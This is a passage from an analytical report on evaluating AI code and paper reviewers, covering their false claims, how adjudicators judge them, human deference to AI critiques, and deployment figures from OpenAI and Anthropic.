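*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports rates per criticism. Its 45 scientists judged 2,960 criticisms that the journals' own reviewers or AI models had made of 82 papers. They marked each criticism as correct or not, then rated the correct ones for significance. The lowest rating, "not significant", was for minor points that the reviewer should have left out, which is close to the definition of a nitpick.

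| Reviewer | Criticisms judged correct | Correct criticisms judged "not significant" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 7% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 32% |

The middle column averages across papers, and the last column pools all criticisms by each type of reviewer. The models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but not more often than the worst. They also made fewer trivial criticisms than either, which is the reverse of the 2024 result.

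The instructions probably explain much of that reversal. The researchers told the models to make no more than five criticisms, to include only significant ones, and to expect experts to check them. The human reviewers had no such limit. The rate of nitpicks from model critics can therefore change a great deal with the prompt.

The scientists also wrote 260 comments about specific weaknesses in the AI reviews. Only five were about quotations that the model had garbled or made up. In 37, the model had said the paper lacked something it contained. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, and the expert replied with the line numbers of the correction. The largest group, 100 comments, was about criticisms that ignored the field's norms or demanded too much. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper did not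 document its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because researchers at CERN normally keep them internal.

Human reviewers seem to make few plainly false claims. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the files that give instructions to AI coding agents. It started from 1,987 substantive review comments, most of them by people, and its adjudicators removed only 25 (1.26%) as confirmed false positives. However, a false claim that nobody could refute would have stayed in the set.

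### What false claims do to the estimated miss rate

In the hypothetical batch of 40 flaws, the critic found 26, and the reviewer found 9 of those 26. If the critic's list contains 40 claims, made up of the 26 real flaws, 6 hallucinated bugs and 8 nitpicks, its precision is 26/40, or 65%. The reviewer made none of the 14 false or trivial claims.

| Claims that the researcher accepts | Number accepted | Reviewer also found | Estimated miss rate |
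|---|---|---|---|
| Real flaws only | 26 | 9 | 65% |
| Real flaws and hallucinated bugs | 32 | 9 | 72% |
| Everything | 40 | 9 | 78% |

Each false claim the researcher accepts adds one to the count of flaws the reviewer seems to have missed. The true miss rate is 70%, so the 72% estimate is closer than the 65% estimate, but only because the hallucinated bugs happened to roughly cancel out the overlap method's underestimate.

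The critic's overall precision also overstates how reliable its list is for finding what the reviewer missed. Nine of its 40 claims match something the reviewer found independently, so only the other 31 could show that the reviewer missed something. Of those 31, 17 (55%) are real. The drop in precision was smaller in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where about 26% of the models' criticisms had no counterpart in a human review. Experts judged 81.8% of these correct and the other 18.2% wrong or unclear. They judged 84.4% of the criticisms that did have a counterpart correct.

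Some benchmarks leave these claims unresolved. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) sorts an AI reviewer's comments into those that match a human reviewer's comment, those that make incorrect claims or refer to code that isn't there, and "plausible" ones, which are factually correct observations that no human reviewer made. It doesn't penalise plausible comments as hallucinations, since human reviews are not exhaustive. But a correct observation may still be a nitpick, so a researcher who wants to know what the human reviewers missed has to decide which plausible comments identify real flaws.

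### Adjudicators miss flaws too

Contractors probably agreed more about named bugs than about nitpicks or overall quality because the three tasks require different judgments. To check for a named bug, a rater compares the critique with a description she has been given. To identify a nitpick, she has to decide how much a true complaint matters. To rate overall quality, she has to weigh several things at once. McAleese and colleagues give the example of one critique that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that contains only two minor quibbles.

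*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* shows the same pattern. When two experts judged the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 85.8% of the time but on its significance only 59.9%.

Even the agreement on correctness is weaker than it looks. Experts agreed on 87.6% of the models' criticisms, but they judged most of these correct, so random verdicts in the same proportions would have matched about 77% of the time. The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.47 for these criticisms, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both experts rejected the same share of criticisms, these figures imply that when one rejected a criticism, the other did too only about half the time. The instructions may have added to the disagreement by telling experts to mark a criticism "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt about any part of it.

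Experts sometimes disagreed because they had looked at different things. One criticism by GPT-5.2 concerned a paper's data files. The first expert reported that all the files were in the folder he had downloaded. The second found empty files in the folder she had received, and the real ones on GitHub. Another expert rejected a criticism by Gemini 3.0 Pro without running the code, writing, "I assume the authors did not make this mistake." He added that it would be a significant issue if they had.

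An adjudicator who assumes that the authors were right will reject some real flaws, which lowers the estimated miss rate. In the hypothetical batch, she would easily recognise the 9 flaws that the reviewer also found. If she wrongly rejected 5 of the 17 that the reviewer missed, 21 flaws would remain, and the estimated miss rate would fall from 65% to 57% (12/21). This error is likely when the adjudicator comes from the same group as the reviewer, because she may reject a flaw for the same reason the reviewer missed it.

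AI adjudicators are cheaper, but researchers usually test them against human verdicts. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. This test can't show that it outperforms them, because correctly accepting a flaw that the expert had rejected would count as an error. The researchers also found that AI adjudicators were too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms, which is a serious weakness when the critic is a model that writes detailed comments.

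*HalluJudge* (2026) describes a narrower tool for finding review comments that don't fit the code they refer to. In tests on software projects at Atlassian, its precision and catch rate for such comments were both 0.85. If it did as well on the invented batch, it would remove about five of the six hallucinated bugs, along with one real finding. It might do worse on a comment like the one about `Crypto`, which refers to a real line of the program but is wrong about the library.

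A researcher who knows an adjudicator's error rates can correct for them. Say that the adjudicator accepts 90% of real flaws and 20% of false or trivial claims. She would accept about 18 of the 31 claims that the reviewer didn't make. The corrected share of real flaws is then

(18/31 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 54%,

or about 17 of the 31, which is the right number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies this formula, known as the Rogan-Gladen correction, to an AI judge that decided whether two reviewers had made the same criticism. The correction gives a total without showing which claims are real. It also requires a test of the adjudicator on claims whose truth is already known, and those claims must be about as hard to judge as the ones on the critic's list.

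### When the list of known flaws is incomplete

Researchers can avoid adjudication by comparing a critic's claims with a list of known flaws and counting any claim not on the list as false. This understates the critic's precision. If the list were the reviewer's 12 findings, only 9 of the critic's 40 claims would match, and its precision would appear to be 23% instead of 65%.

A more careful list has the same problem to a lesser degree. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a set of 50 proposed code changes that experts reviewed several times. Each pass found real issues that the previous one had missed, and the researchers saw no sign that the list was nearly complete. The version they used had 136 issues. It lacked 41 groups of concerns that at least three automated reviewers had raised, and it included six issues that all 20 of the tools they tracked had missed. Agreement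 among three tools doesn't prove that a concern is real, because models share mistakes, but it does make the concern worth checking.

Zhang and colleagues propose counting a comment as useful if the programmer who wrote the change edits the code in response. This lets them assess hundreds of thousands of changes, and the programmer knows more about the project than an outside expert does. But she may ignore a real flaw because she is busy, and the researchers acknowledge that some useful suggestions go unused. To test the method, they had experts judge 150 comments without seeing how the programmers had responded. The experts judged that 60.7% of the comments were about real issues, and programmers tended to act more often on comments from the tools that the experts rated more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.69 across 11 tools). This supports using programmers' edits to rank tools, but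 it doesn't show that any particular ignored comment was wrong.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

The share of false claims on a critic's list is partly a choice by its developers. McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated bugs more often were also more likely to catch real ones. They designed CriticGPT's search step, Force Sampling Beam Search, to control this trade-off without retraining the model. It relies on the reward model, which predicts how highly a contractor would rate a critique overall, and works as follows:

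1. The program adds the marker that opens a quoted passage, which forces the critic to pick a part of the answer and comment on it.
2. The critic writes four different continuations.
3. The reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best two.
4. The program removes the signal that ends each text, along with any final paragraph that has no quoted passage. It then adds the marker again to force another comment, and the critic writes four continuations of each text.
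5. After four rounds, the program compares all the critiques it has collected and picks the one with the highest value of reward score + (bonus × number of quoted passages).

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The bonus determines how long the chosen critique is likely to be. The next table shows its effect on three invented critiques.

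| Critique | Reward score | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 0.2 | Total with a bonus of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 comments | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 comments | 0.7 | 0.7 | **1.5** | 2.3 |
| 6 comments | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | **2.5** |

With no bonus, the program picks the shortest critique. With a larger bonus, it picks critiques with more comments, even if their reward scores are lower. These are more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. McAleese and colleagues tried four bonus sizes, which produced CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four or five comments. The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive but never very precise, so the search doesn't replace training.

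A critic's catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without its precision at the same setting, and so is a miss rate that a researcher estimates from the critic's list without adjudication. With a large bonus, the critic in the invented batch might make 70 claims, 32 of them real flaws, and the reviewer might have found 10 of those 32. If the researcher accepted every claim, the reviewer's miss rate would be 60/70, or 86%. After adjudication, it would be 22/32, or 69%. The critic's false and trivial claims account for the whole 17-point difference.

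McAleese and colleagues do not know which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

Better information can improve both precision and the catch rate. Trębacz and colleagues gave a GPT-5 reviewer access to the whole codebase and let it run programs, whereas earlier reviewers had usually seen only the proposed change. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Developers can still trade precision against the catch rate by changing the instructions, which can ask for anything from only the most critical issues to as many findings as possible.

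### When a finding is worth showing

In deployed code review, every comment takes up a programmer's time. Trębacz and colleagues want the findings they show to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If catching a real bug saves 60 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15, then checking a comment with probability p of being correct saves an average of 60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) minutes, or 75p − 25. This is positive when p is above 1/3. Checking a comment that is 65% likely to be correct saves about 24 minutes on average, while checking one that is 20% likely to be correct loses 10.

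The threshold depends very much on how serious the problem is. For a bug that would waste only 20 minutes, a comment is worth showing only if it is at least 71% likely to be correct. If fixing a problem early saves less time than checking the comment takes, the comment isn't worth showing even when it is certainly right. The rule therefore excludes many nitpicks without treating them as wrong. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

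For the automatic checks that score a model's code during training, they instead try to catch as many mistakes as possible and accept that the checker will be over-sensitive. One reason is that no programmer has to read each finding, which largely eliminates the time spent checking. If a false alarm in training did as much harm as 5 wasted minutes and the other figures stayed the same, the break-even probability would fall from 33% to about 8%. Training-time checkers can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the programmer intended. Programmers who see too many false alarms from a deployed reviewer may also stop reading its comments altogether.

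False alarms in training still do some harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy its checker may learn to write overly cautious or stylised code, so they train the deployed reviewer separately.

Using a critic to measure what people miss is closer to using one in training than in deployment. The researcher can discard a false claim during adjudication, but she can't count a flaw that the critic found and left out. An over-sensitive critic is therefore better for this purpose, provided that someone checks its whole list. Trębacz and colleagues tuned their reviewer for deployment by giving up some of its catch rate to make its comments more reliable, so it will report fewer of the flaws that people missed.

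### False alarms when most answers are sound

Precision also depends on how many flaws there are to find. For example, a critic might catch 65% of flaws and make an average of 0.5 false claims per answer, whether or not the answer is sound.

| Flaws per 100 answers | Real findings | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 50 | 57% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 50 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 50 | 1% |

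The critic is the same in each row. More than half of its claims are true when there is one flaw per answer, but about seven out of eight are false when there is one flaw in every ten answers. Using the times of 60, 10 and 15 minutes, showing all of its claims would save time only if there were more than about 38 flaws per 100 answers.

Every program in OpenAI's 2024 tests contained at least one known bug, so the critics' precision on them was probably higher than it would be on ordinary answers. The search step makes this more concerning because it forces the critic to comment on some passage of every answer, even a perfect one.

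Even without the search step, only 24% of CriticGPT's reports on answers rated "flawless" led contractors to confirm a substantial problem. The rest were not necessarily hallucinated, since a small but real flaw would not have lowered the rating much.

A developer can improve these odds by choosing which answers people check. When McAleese and colleagues prioritized answers whose critiques had high reward-model scores, contractors were more likely to find a real problem and saw fewer hallucinated ones. But this adds another selection effect to any measurement of the detection gap. The highest-scoring critiques are the most convincing, so the selected answers will contain missed flaws more often than answers in the collection as a whole.

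## What reviewers do when a critic's comments are in front of them

A critic can find flaws that reviewers miss and still be of little help, because reviewers may reject a correct comment, accept a false one, or stop looking for flaws the critic left out. In 2022, reviewers with eight suggestions from a critic still missed 55% of the planted flaws. The experiments differ considerably in how much a critic's comments reduce the share of flaws that reviewers miss.

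### Contractors with a pre-filled critique

In the 2024 experiment, some contractors started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. McAleese and colleagues report that contractors often kept comments unchanged and often deleted them, but less often reworded them or added new ones.

The researchers tested these human-critic teams on bugs that raters had already detected. The teams covered all the clear and severe problems much more often than contractors alone, but about as often as CriticGPT alone. The teams' critiques contained nitpicks and hallucinated bugs less often than CriticGPT's, but more often than those of unaided contractors.

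The contractors therefore helped mainly by filtering the critic's comments. Most of the comments they deleted were probably trivial or false, because deleting real findings would have made the critiques less complete, and the contractors added little to make up for such losses. They also filtered better than CriticGPT's search step did. At a similar rate of false claims, contractors working with CriticGPT produced more comprehensive critiques than CriticGPT did alone.

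Other contractors preferred critiques written by a person working with CriticGPT to those written by a person alone 60.4% of the time (approximate 95% range 56% to 65%). They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those written by a person alone 62.8% of the time, so adding a person to the critic brought no measurable gain in preference. These bugs were fairly easy for people to find, so the critic may have helped less than it would have with subtler ones.

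OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing a hallucinated bug, but it doesn't give a rate. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce new biases into the ratings. If unaided raters make different mistakes, some of these will cancel out in training, but raters who all read comments from the same critic may make the same mistake, and the reward model will learn it.

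### Choosing between two solutions to a hard problem

In a test on competition programming problems, contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one of two solutions. They were slightly more accurate when they had a model-written critique of each solution, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Deciding which solution failed is a harder test of assistance than writing a critique. A contractor who copies a correct comment into her critique gets credit for it even if she doesn't understand it. Here she couldn't simply rely on the critic's comments, because critics can also make plausible complaints about correct code.

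McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power compared with the search that produced the solutions. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, whereas the critic wrote a single critique of each solution and could not spot the bugs. This critic was an early model without the search step, and the researchers did little to test whether more computing power would have helped it. The result is weak evidence about what a stronger critic could do, but it does show that people who can't find a flaw gain little from a critic that can't find it either.

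### Developers who started from ChatGPT's review

Tufano and colleagues tested a critic that found some of the flaws and missed others. In their study, 29 developers completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked unaided. In the second, they started from a review that ChatGPT had written, and could keep, change or delete its comments and add more. In the third, they started from a review that covered every injected flaw. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was generated automatically.

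| | Unaided | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults in the starting review (average) | none | 42% | 100% |
| Injected faults in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

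Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the injected faults than unaided developers. They kept 89% of its comments on average, but found almost none of the injected faults it had missed.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of finding a fault were almost the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% range for the odds with the review runs from about half to double the odds without it. If unaided developers catch 50% of the faults, developers with the review might catch anywhere from 33% to 67%.

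ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two developers who had not taken part rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The injected faults averaged 2.2, other issues that unaided developers had found averaged 1.8, and other issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's comments praised a method's logic and suggested adding an explanation to code that was already clear. Yet ChatGPT missed a serious bug in a number converter, which used base 8 instead of 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

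The automated reviews did not save time either. Developers took somewhat longer with them, although the differences were not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings. Even correct comments take time to check. Developers with the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, while unaided developers spent 12 minutes writing theirs.

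Reviewers' confidence did not change significantly either. A reviewer who overlooks part of a program because of the critic's comments may therefore feel as sure of her review as anyone else, and asking how confident she is won't reveal the problem.

### How comments can hide other flaws

Tufano and colleagues think that the automated review biased what developers looked at. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting point that someone else has supplied. When a critic comments on a line, the reviewer reads the line, decides whether the comment is right and perhaps rewrites it, which leaves less time for the rest of the program. A long list of comments may also make her think that someone has already searched the code thoroughly. If the critic marks ten lines and misses a bug in an eleventh, she may be less likely to find that bug than if she had seen no comments.

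The catch rates alone don't prove that developers searched less carefully when they had ChatGPT's review. If ChatGPT and the developers had found faults independently, a developer who searched as usual and accepted all of ChatGPT's correct comments would have caught about 71% of the faults (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). The actual median was 50%. But a developer who searched as carefully as before would also reach only 50% if ChatGPT mostly found faults that she would have found anyway.

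The lines that developers commented on are better evidence. A typical review covered about as much code with ChatGPT's comments as without them, but different developers' reviews overlapped more. Developers with ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, while unaided developers commented on 484. Those with ChatGPT's review still reported an average of 4.7 issues beyond the ChatGPT comments they kept, compared with 7.7 in an unaided review. The drop is partly because ChatGPT had already listed some issues they would have reported.

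Earlier experiments that Tufano and colleagues cite also suggest that attention affects which bugs reviewers find. In one, with 106 participants, reviewers were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the review. In another, with 85 participants, seeing existing comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment can therefore help reviewers find flaws beyond the one it describes, if it reminds them to look for others of the same type.

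Anchoring would also reduce the benefit of having several reviewers, since people who read the same comments are more likely to miss the same flaws. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With so few raters, the closer agreement could be due to chance. But if reading the same critique also leads reviewers to notice the same flaws, their agreement is weak evidence that they haven't missed any.

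### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

To measure deference, researchers need to know what reviewers decide both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. The clearest recent figures come from fact-checking rather than code review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI assistant had searched the web for evidence on each sentence and reached a verdict. The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people. Each group saw a different part of the assistant's work or none of it.

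The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, less often than unaided raters. When it was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, raters who saw this material did significantly worse than unaided raters.

Overall accuracy did not change significantly, because the two effects roughly cancelled out. A gain of 15 percentage points on the 60.5% of sentences the assistant got right would be cancelled by a loss of about 23 points on the rest. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time, with effects of the same size, overall accuracy would have risen by about 11 points. Raters would have been no better at recognising its mistakes, but it would have made fewer for them to follow. Accuracy can therefore rise with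 a strong critic even when raters defer to it heavily.

Raters did best when they saw only the search results and quoted evidence. They were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant was right and 64.0% of the time when it was wrong. Unaided raters were correct 61.5% of the time when the assistant was wrong. Raters who saw only the evidence had no verdict to adopt, so they had to reach their own. Another group saw arguments for each answer. These raters did not over-rely on the assistant, but it also didn't help them when it was right.

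A critic's comment is more like the verdict than the evidence, because it claims that something is wrong. If the comment included an input that makes the program fail, the reviewer could check the claim by running the code. This might reduce deference for the same reason the quoted evidence did, but Jain and colleagues did not test it on code.

The effect of assistance also changed with practice. By a later round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the low-confidence sentences, showing raters the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the assistant's full work, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A measurement of how much a critic helps may therefore become outdated as reviewers improve, even if the critic stays the same.

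Two other experiments found that people follow wrong advice, although neither used code. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people who saw it made more wrong decisions than a control group without suggestions. Expertise seems to protect people somewhat, since the tutors followed wrong suggestions less than the online participants did in most conditions, though not when the AI gave only its reasoning.

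*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested people on general questions. In one experiment, access to AI advice lowered the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. It also made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgment and much more confident. Raising the stakes reduced the increase in confidence but did not significantly change the loss of accuracy. A rater who says "I can't tell" at least signals that someone else should check the answer, so a critic's false comment may do harm by making her less willing to admit she can't tell.

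If reviewers always deferred to the critic, there would be little reason to have them review its comments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of such deference among raters who are "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation. CriticGPT's contractors deleted many comments, so they clearly did not always defer. But reviewers also need to catch flaws the critic missed, and they can be good at deleting false comments without catching any of those flaws.

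### Showing the critic's review afterwards

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers an automated review only after they have submitted their own comments. That way, they search the whole program without knowing what the critic marked, and can still add its findings afterwards. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people for an initial decision before showing them AI advice reduced over-reliance on it.

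Reviewers take longer this way because they have to do a full unaided review and then check the critic's comments as well. A developer who adopted a critic to speed up ratings would get slower ones. Reviewers might also search less carefully if they know a critic will follow, which would bring back part of the problem.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, who each reviewed two proposed code changes. For one change, an AI assistant began with a summary and possible concerns. For the other, it only answered questions. The researchers included this second version partly to avoid the narrowing of attention that Tufano and colleagues had found. Participants generally preferred the AI to go first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. The study didn't measure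 how many flaws they found, so it doesn't show whether they reviewed better that way.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomized trials at Meta of a tool that writes code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these changes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta collapsed the changes by default, so that reviewers had to click to see them. This let reviewers skip the checking but did not make it faster, and a reviewer who never opens a critic's comments gets no help from them.

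Showing the critic's comments after a reviewer has submitted her own review also helps researchers. Her first submission gives her unaided catch rate, and her final one shows what the critic added, since the same person reviewed the same answer both times.

### What an assisted catch rate measures

Tufano and colleagues gave developers a complete review that already listed every injected fault, and the developers' final reviews usually contained all of them. Their miss rate was close to zero because the researchers had written the list, so an assisted catch rate can't be used to measure how well reviewers find faults themselves.

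With an ordinary critic, the assisted catch rate is

c × k + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the critic's catch rate, k is the share of its real findings that the reviewer keeps, and h is her catch rate on the flaws it missed. The first term depends on the critic's skill and the reviewer's willingness to accept its comments. Only the second depends on flaws she finds without its help, and even this may be lower than it would have been if she had worked alone.

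In the invented batch of 40 flaws, the critic found 26 and missed 14. A reviewer who copies all of its comments without reading the program has an assisted catch rate of 65% (26 of 40). A more careful reviewer might wrongly reject 3 of the critic's real findings but find 3 of the 14 flaws it missed, as she did when working alone, which would give her the same rate. If a weaker critic had found only 12 of the flaws, the first reviewer's rate would drop to 30% without any change in her behaviour.

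The number of false claims helps to identify the first reviewer, who would also copy all 14 of the critic's nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. To measure anchoring as well, a researcher would need to leave some known flaws out of the critic's comments and compare how often assisted and unaided reviewers find those flaws.

Tufano and colleagues' published data would allow a small version of this comparison. ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the injected faults on average, and the final reviews covered a median of 50%. If developers kept all of ChatGPT's correct findings, they caught about 14% of the faults it had missed (roughly 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points). Those faults may have been harder than average, so the 14% should be compared with unaided developers' catch rate on the same faults, rather than with the 50% they caught overall. The difference between the two rates would be an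 estimate of how much ChatGPT's comments drew developers away from what it had missed.

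## Deployed code review: what critics find that people miss, and the reverse

Software companies now run critics on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code that colleagues check before the project accepts them. The flaws in these changes occur naturally, and nobody knows how many there are. The evidence suggests that critics find real bugs that human reviewers let through, as expected from the laboratory results, but people also raise many problems that critics miss.

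### Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for deployment. By October 2025, the reviewer they built for OpenAI was reviewing more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. If the reviewer left only one comment on each Codex pull request it criticised, it prompted changes in about 17% of all Codex pull requests (0.36 × 0.46).

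Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model doing different tasks, so they may share blind spots. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on human-written code and Codex's code, but acknowledge that they can't measure this cleanly. The share of comments that lead to a change can't be used to detect a shared blind spot, because a bug the reviewer misses draws no comment. In a separate test on known issues, the reviewer found a larger share of the issues in human-written code than in Codex's code. Those issues came from an earlier reviewer model's comments, which people had confirmed, so the test left out flaws that only people notice.

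In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a system in which several AI agents search a pull request for bugs and then try to filter out false alarms. Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests getting substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Its engineers marked less than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. One finding concerned a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

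### Why these figures don't give a miss rate

The authentication bug is an example of a flaw that human reviewers missed, and the share of OpenAI's comments that authors act on suggests that such cases are not rare. But neither company reports how many flaws the pull requests contained or which ones human reviewers found, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from their figures.

The rise from 16% to 54% in the share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive comments compares two periods, not the same pull requests with and without the system. The company's engineers were also producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and Anthropic says its customers complain that many pull requests are only skimmed. The low starting figure may therefore reflect an overloaded team. It is also unclear who wrote the earlier comments. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*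 attributes them to human reviewers, but Anthropic doesn't say so, and it already offered a simpler AI review tool. Some pull requests without a comment may have had no flaws, and a substantive comment isn't necessarily about a bug.

The figure of less than 1% marked incorrect depends on how many findings engineers assessed. If the system makes 1,000 findings and engineers judge 40 of them, rejecting 8, they have marked 0.8% of all findings as incorrect, but 20% of those they judged. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings engineers judged. An unmarked finding could be right or wrong, and engineers may not have read it.

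Anthropic also reports an average of 7.5 findings on pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on those that change fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 findings per 1,000 lines in the large ones and more than 10 in the small ones. Without a count of the bugs present, we can't tell whether large changes contain fewer bugs per line, perhaps because more of the code is routine, or the system misses a larger share of them.

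Both companies are reporting on their own products and chose which figures to publish. The most relevant outcome would be the number of bugs found after a pull request passes review. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer cases where accepted code later needed a bug fix, but give no number.

### Bugs that human reviewers let through

CRBugBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, supplies part of the missing count because each of its code changes contains at least one known bug. To find bugs that human review had let through, the researchers started from later bug fixes in open-source projects. They traced the faulty lines back to the pull request that introduced them, then used a language model to discard cases where that pull request had not caused the bug.

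Each AI agent received the project as it stood before the change, with all later history removed. It also saw the pull request's title and description, but no hint that there was a bug. A panel of three language models decided whether any of the agent's findings matched the known bug. The researchers checked 40 of the bugs by hand and judged that 37 were real and detectable by a reviewer.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. This is strong evidence that a critic can find natural bugs that people miss. Across the whole benchmark, the agent caught 71.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, caught 47.7%.

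The benchmark can't show how useful the reviews would have been to the developers. Claude Opus 5 made an average of 6.8 findings on each change whose bug people had found late, and the researchers did not check whether the findings that didn't match the known bug were correct.

Yang and colleagues say that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure is 50% plus the agent's 64.2% of the other half, because the researchers fixed the human share at 50% when they built the benchmark. They add that their search turned up about as many bugs found before acceptance as after. But that balance depends partly on how many review comments and bug fixes they sampled, and neither group includes bugs that nobody has found.

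### Where the agents fail

Agents did best on bugs visible in the changed lines. The odds of catching such a bug were 2.6 times the odds of catching one that required knowledge of the project, a check of other files or a run of the program. Agents caught severe bugs more easily than minor ones, and functional bugs more easily than usability bugs. In *CR-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of AI reviewers, agents also caught high-severity defects at higher rates and struggled with defects that depended on the wider system.

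Yang and colleagues also tested agents on 800 pull requests from two very large private codebases at one company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The researchers estimate that this difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models saw the open-source projects, including the later bug fixes, during training, whereas they can't have seen the private code.

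Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In 2024, OpenAI's contractors probably also missed bugs in code they had looked at.

Some agents accepted what the programmer had written about the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both described what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

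Running the code would expose some of these mistakes, but agents ran code in only about 8% of their steps. Claude Opus 5 ran it somewhat more often than the GPT models, which helped it find a few bugs that others missed. In one case, it downloaded archived web pages, ran the changed program on them, and showed that the program failed on most of the livestream pages it tested.

Human reviewers did relatively better on bugs that make code harder to maintain, while agents did relatively better on severe bugs and those that make a program unreliable.

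### Concerns that people raise and critics miss

Critics look much weaker when researchers check how many of the concerns raised by people they also raise. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* tested three AI reviewers on 446 pull requests that changed instructions for AI coding agents. These instructions are written in ordinary prose and cover matters such as which commands to run and which files to leave alone. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that the researchers considered valid. Codex raised 1.3% of them, Claude Code 3.2% and OpenCode 3.9%. Together, the three raised 6.9%.

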